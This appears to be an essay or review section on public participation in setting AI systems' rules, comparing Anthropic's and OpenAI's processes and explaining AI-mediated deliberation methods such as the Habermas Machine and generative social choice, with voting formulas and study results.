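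In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these talks "might inform" the constitution and its training methods. One has already led to an experiment: after scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved less on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause made the difference. Contributing an idea that researchers can test is a useful kind of participation, but it does not require representing anyone.

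The two companies also write for different readers. OpenAI writes mainly for people, including users and policymakers who may want to challenge a rule. Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and acknowledges that it has put precision ahead of accessibility. Both documents are easier to criticise than a reward model, whose priorities are hidden in its parameters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles in general have this advantage because the public can read and debate them. Being able to debate a document does not by itself give people any power to change it.

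### Legitimacy and expertise

People who want the public to write an AI system's rules usually argue first from legitimacy. OpenAI writes that "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave", yet its staff make the final decisions. Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel's argument that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory. They add that people who disagree with the principles may still accept them if the process for choosing them was fair. Every participant in their study could propose statements and had an equal vote.

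A second argument is that developers are unusual people, so their models may reflect the values of a narrow part of society. The experiment offers some support for this, since about half of the ideas differed between the two constitutions. Members of the public wrote a principle about accessibility. Anthropic's staff had not, though they were not hostile to disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution also showed less bias, and better results would count in favour of public input even for someone who thought a company had every right to write its own rules.

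Supporters of expertise reply that a majority can endorse an unjust norm. If most people in a country think that women should not hold senior jobs, a constitution based on an accurate survey will include that belief even though it is unfair. Requiring agreement across opinion groups helps only if the people harmed by the norm form their own group and the researchers have included them.

In a similar prompt from Hitzig and colleagues, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants opposed helping the manager even by legal means, and they wanted a warning about the penalties for discrimination. The participants were inconsistent here rather than unjust, because they favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Someone has to reconcile such answers before a model can follow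 them, and Hitzig and colleagues admit that their shortened list of criteria often reflects participants' dominant views.

Even if majorities are sometimes wrong, that does not mean experts should rule. Steingrüber and Baum call rule by people with special moral knowledge "epistocratic" and argue that it lacks a theoretical justification. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct and how to settle the question, so an expert cannot show everyone else that a given rule is right. A democratic process offers a political justification instead. OpenAI similarly argues that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs between values to make.

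Steingrüber and Baum are also cautious about the democratic side. Aligning a model by vote still imposes the winners' rules on the losers, even though one reason to prefer democracy is that it prevents some people from illegitimately imposing their will on others. This is easier to accept when dissatisfied users can switch to another system, and much harder when a single company dominates the market. They conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

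A sensible combination of public and developer input would separate knowledge of consequences from judgements about values. OpenAI's staff probably know more than survey participants about how tailored political messages could be used at scale, but they have no comparable advantage in deciding how much freedom of expression is worth giving up to prevent such use. OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again. If participants still wanted the more permissive rule, the disagreement would have been about values, and expertise would have been a weaker reason to overrule them.

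### How much decision power each company handed over

The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues ranks arrangements like these by how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. At Level 0, the organisation's leaders decide alone, and at Level 1, a democratic process informs their decision. The organisation transfers more power at each higher level, until the process makes binding decisions and eventually controls its own agenda and rules.

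| Case | The public's part | Who decided the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Proposed statements and voted on them | Researchers, largely by following the votes |
| OpenAI's 2025 comparison | Ranked prepared responses and gave reasons | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Gave feedback and took part in earlier surveys | OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | None by vote; outside specialists gave comments | Anthropic |

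OpenAI's 2025 comparison fits Level 1 because participants' rankings informed the reviewers, who could still reject any proposal. The 2026 Model Spec still reflects some of that input, but its usual revision process is closer to Level 0, because the people who fill in feedback forms or publish criticism are volunteers and do not represent users as a whole. Anthropic's consultation with specialists and religious groups is also closer to Level 0, however seriously the company takes their advice.

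The public's power in Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. Within the experiment, participants did more than inform a decision, because their votes largely determined what went into the constitution. But the researchers set the agenda, the cut-off and the final wording, and participants voted on separate statements instead of the finished document. The constitution was also for a research model. When Anthropic wrote a new constitution for its main Claude models in 2026, its own staff led the work and made the final decisions.

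Either company could move up a level without giving up all its safety rules. Anthropic could put a few disputed sections of its constitution to a representative group and promise beforehand to adopt the result within published limits. OpenAI could do the same for the defaults in its Model Spec, since a mistake there would be easier to reverse than one in its rules against catastrophic harm.

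## Group statements selected by predicted approval

In Collective Constitutional AI, staff merged and reworded the public's statements by hand. A language model can do this in seconds and produce many versions, but the group still needs a way to choose among them. Several research teams have built systems that predict how much each person would approve of each version and then apply a stated rule to the predictions. In the general template for democratic AI, the options are possible statements, $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted approval, and $W$ is the rule.

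### Ranking candidates with a welfare function

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built such a system at DeepMind. Groups of four or five people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then read one person's opinion and one candidate at a time, and scored how far that person would agree. To choose a candidate, the system combined the scores with a social welfare function from this family:

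$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the function penalizes inequality. At $\alpha = 0$, the function gives the average approval. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the geometric mean of everyone's approval, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the approval of the worst-off member.

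In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. The chosen statement opposed a ban, and they rated their agreement with it 5, 7, 3 and 7 out of 7. The 3 came from the one person who wanted a ban. The table compares those ratings with the ratings for an invented, blander statement that everyone rates 5.

| Statement | Average ($\alpha = 0$) | Product ($\alpha = 1$) | $\alpha = 2$ | Worst-off member |
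|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes a ban (5, 7, 3, 7) | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Blander (5, 5, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average and the product select the first statement, while functions with more concern for inequality select the second.

Most of the tests selected statements by average predicted approval. On questions that divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same language model without the selection step, so the predictions helped. The statements also reflected the particular opinions given to the system. When Bakker and colleagues left out some people's opinions without telling them, those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same.

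Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the team selected statements by the average of members' predicted approval, by the product, or by the worst-off member's approval. They expected each function to do best by its own measure, but none did. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what they expected: the worst-off member approved more of statements selected for average approval than of statements selected for the worst-off member's approval. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting for the average already helped dissenters, which would leave the other functions little to add.

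Another reason may be the way they trained the reward model. Training compared two statements at a time for the same person, so only the difference between that person's two scores mattered. Adding 3 to all of one person's scores would change neither the training loss nor which statement has the highest average, but it could change which person appears worst off. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were comparable between people, but nothing in this training ensures this. A developer could thus announce a rule meant to protect the worst-off member without benefiting that person.

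### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, much of the same team replaced scores with rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

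1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements, a reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected a winner. The system repeated this step to produce several statements.
3. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selected one.
4. Each member wrote a critique of it, and the system used the critiques to produce revised statements.
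5. The members ranked the revised statements, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule was the Schulze method, which starts from head-to-head majorities. A path from option $y$ to option $z$ is a chain in which each option beats the next, and its strength is the narrowest margin along the way:

$$S(y,z) = \max_{\text{paths from } y \text{ to } z} \;\; \min_{\text{steps on the path}} \; (\text{majority margin})$$

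Option $y$ ranks above $z$ if $S(y,z)$ is greater than $S(z,y)$. In the earlier cycle with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, so the path from A to B has a strength of 1. B beats C by 3 votes and C beats A by 7, so the path from B to A has a strength of 3 and B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, with path strengths of 3 and 1, and wins.

The method always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters here because one language model wrote all the candidates. Using rankings avoids comparing scores between people, since adding 3 to all of one person's scores leaves their ranking unchanged. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people strongly endorsed.

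### Human mediators and changes of mind

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The researchers picked each mediator at random from the participants, trained them and offered them a bonus for each winning statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show how the machine would compare with professionals.

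Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The paper's summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, perhaps because raters thought its statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

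Critiques improved the statements. Members chose the revised version over the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

To measure agreement on the issue itself, the researchers asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a plain proposal, such as lowering the voting age to 16. Group agreement is the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five split 3–2 scores 20 and one split 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a 3–2 group raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions.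 In the first of three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. This suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. The effect may not require an AI mediator, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

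### Minority views in the text and in the group

The researchers used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of the proposal.

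The voting rule does not explain this balance. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it is the Condorcet winner, and the Schulze method selects it however the other two rank it. The minority's influence must have come mainly from the critiques and the candidates that the language model wrote. A different language model could produce worse results for minorities under the same rule.

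The revised statements leaned towards the minority, but opinion shifted, on balance, towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds while the minority grew in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved, which is some evidence that people weren't simply swayed by repetition.

They repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Agreement rose by a similar amount. On five of nine questions, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. A bias in the language model could also cause such a shift, but the researchers found no significant sign of one. The assembly did not include the expert testimony that usually precedes deliberation,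 so participants relied on what their group already knew.

### Several statements for a divided group

A deeply split group may have no single statement worth endorsing, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) selects a slate of $k$ statements, which may contradict one another. The method uses a language model to estimate how well a given statement captures a given person's view, and to generate the new statement that would best suit a given set of people.

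If $n$ people share $k$ statements, a group of $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve one. Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires a way of assigning people to statements in equal numbers, with $\omega(i)$ as person $i$'s statement, such that no group $S$, statement $a$ and threshold $\vartheta$ meet all three of these conditions:

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(a) \ge \vartheta \;\text{ for all } i \in S, \qquad u_i(\omega(i)) < \vartheta \;\text{ for all } i \in S$$

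With 100 people and five statements, a violation would be 20 people who all rate some missing statement at least "excellent" and all rate their own statement lower. The procedure for avoiding this is simple:

1. Find the statement whose $n/k$ keenest supporters, among the people still unassigned, have the highest minimum rating.
2. Add it to the slate, assign those supporters to it and set them aside.
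3. Repeat until the slate has $k$ statements.

To see why this works, suppose a group $S$ had a valid complaint about a missing statement $a$. When the procedure first assigned a member of $S$, all of $S$ was still available, so it could have chosen $a$ and assigned $n/k$ people to a statement they rate at least $\vartheta$. Because it chose the best statement available, everyone it assigned in that round, including the member of $S$, must rate their statement at least $\vartheta$, which contradicts the complaint.

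The guarantee is limited because a group has no valid complaint if even one of its members is satisfied, and in this example a group of 19 has no claim. The proof also assumes that the language model answers every question perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested the model's predictions on statements people had already rated from 0 to 6, the average error was 0.93.

In a pilot in August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, using the assignment that gave the highest average rating. 84 people were assigned a statement that they said captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", a best-case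 figure because the assignment was based on their ratings. The figure was 78 for five statements that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the same survey answers without the selection procedure.

The slates differed more clearly when the researchers looked for complaints, meaning groups whose members would all have preferred, in the sense of the definition, the same statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' slate and nine for GPT-4o's, both well below the 20 needed for a violation. However, the researchers could check only the statements on the two slates, whereas the guarantee covers every possible statement.

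*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, extends the guarantee to imperfect predictions. If the model misjudges ratings by up to $\beta$ points but writes the best statement whenever asked, a group can complain only if every member's rating of the missing statement clears a threshold that their rating of their assigned statement misses by more than $2\beta$ points. If the model's statements attract only a fraction $\gamma$ of the support that the best ones would, groups must be $1/\gamma$ times as large to be protected.

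They also limit the total number of words. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly divided, so their version gives the nine about nine tenths of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Of the alternative statements they sampled, 5–19% revealed a group with a valid complaint, compared with 13–68% for four other methods. GPT-4o supplied both the statements and the ratings, although the evaluation used a different prompt. None of the reviewers or residents judged the result.

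The Bowling Green suggestions came from Polis, the platform that Collective Constitutional AI had used. Governments in Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in making national policy, and the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, for peacebuilding. Polis has a longer record in public decisions, but it highlights statements that participants wrote and voted on, so it does not depend on predicted approval in the same way.

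### Predicted approval and actual consent

Predicting that someone would approve of a statement is not the same as getting their approval. The person may have changed their mind, or the model may have misread a short paragraph. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues also warned that reward models could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. These people would then have less influence even if every predicted vote had equal weight.

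They reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. This is a good answer for the 2024 experiments, in which predictions narrowed the set of candidate statements but members cast the deciding votes. It is less convincing for larger groups. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediation by AI does not reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. As the representatives take over more of this work, the result depends less on each person's own approval.

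A real vote at the end cannot restore a statement that the predicted vote eliminated, because participants never see it. Fish and colleagues have a better safeguard, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the machine's slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a group with a valid complaint. This tests the predictions against real preferences, using a criterion that everyone can know in advance. It works only if somebody has written a good alternative, and participants have to read much more.

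Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Neither safeguard deals with people who misstate their opinions to influence the result. The 2024 experiments relied on participants being sincere, which is easier to expect when the vote has no consequences. A group deciding how to spend a budget might be less sincere.

### Agreement on wording and disagreement on substance

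People can endorse the same text while wanting different things. In Bakker and colleagues' speed-limit example, two people thought the limits were mostly fine and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency. It used one of the third person's reasons but rejected their proposal. Someone who read only the statement would not know that anyone had wanted lower limits.

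Tessler and colleagues respond that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Their 2024 experiments measured opinions on the plain proposal separately, so the rise in agreement was not just an effect of tactful wording. But by the same measure, more than 60% of groups in the first experiment still had members on different sides, or undecided, after the discussion. Publishing that split beside the statement would prevent most misunderstandings. A slate avoids the problem by letting opposing groups keep their own words.

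Some critics object to agreement as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argued in the same year that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The second criticism applies to every system in this section, because participants supplied the opinions but researchers chose approval of a text as the social value.

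Members of the groups also never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues agree that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than talking face to face, though it spares people the pressure to say what others want to hear. They say it is an open question whether a group needs that trust to carry out what it has agreed.

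Tessler and colleagues expect that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland statements that say little. They propose working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would combine these statements ten at a time until one remained. People could inspect the text at every stage, but a minority view could be lost early. If 100 people share a view but each sits at a different table, every table might leave it out, and the later stages would have no record that 100 people held it. Passing each table's main objections to the next stage along with its statement would reduce this risk.
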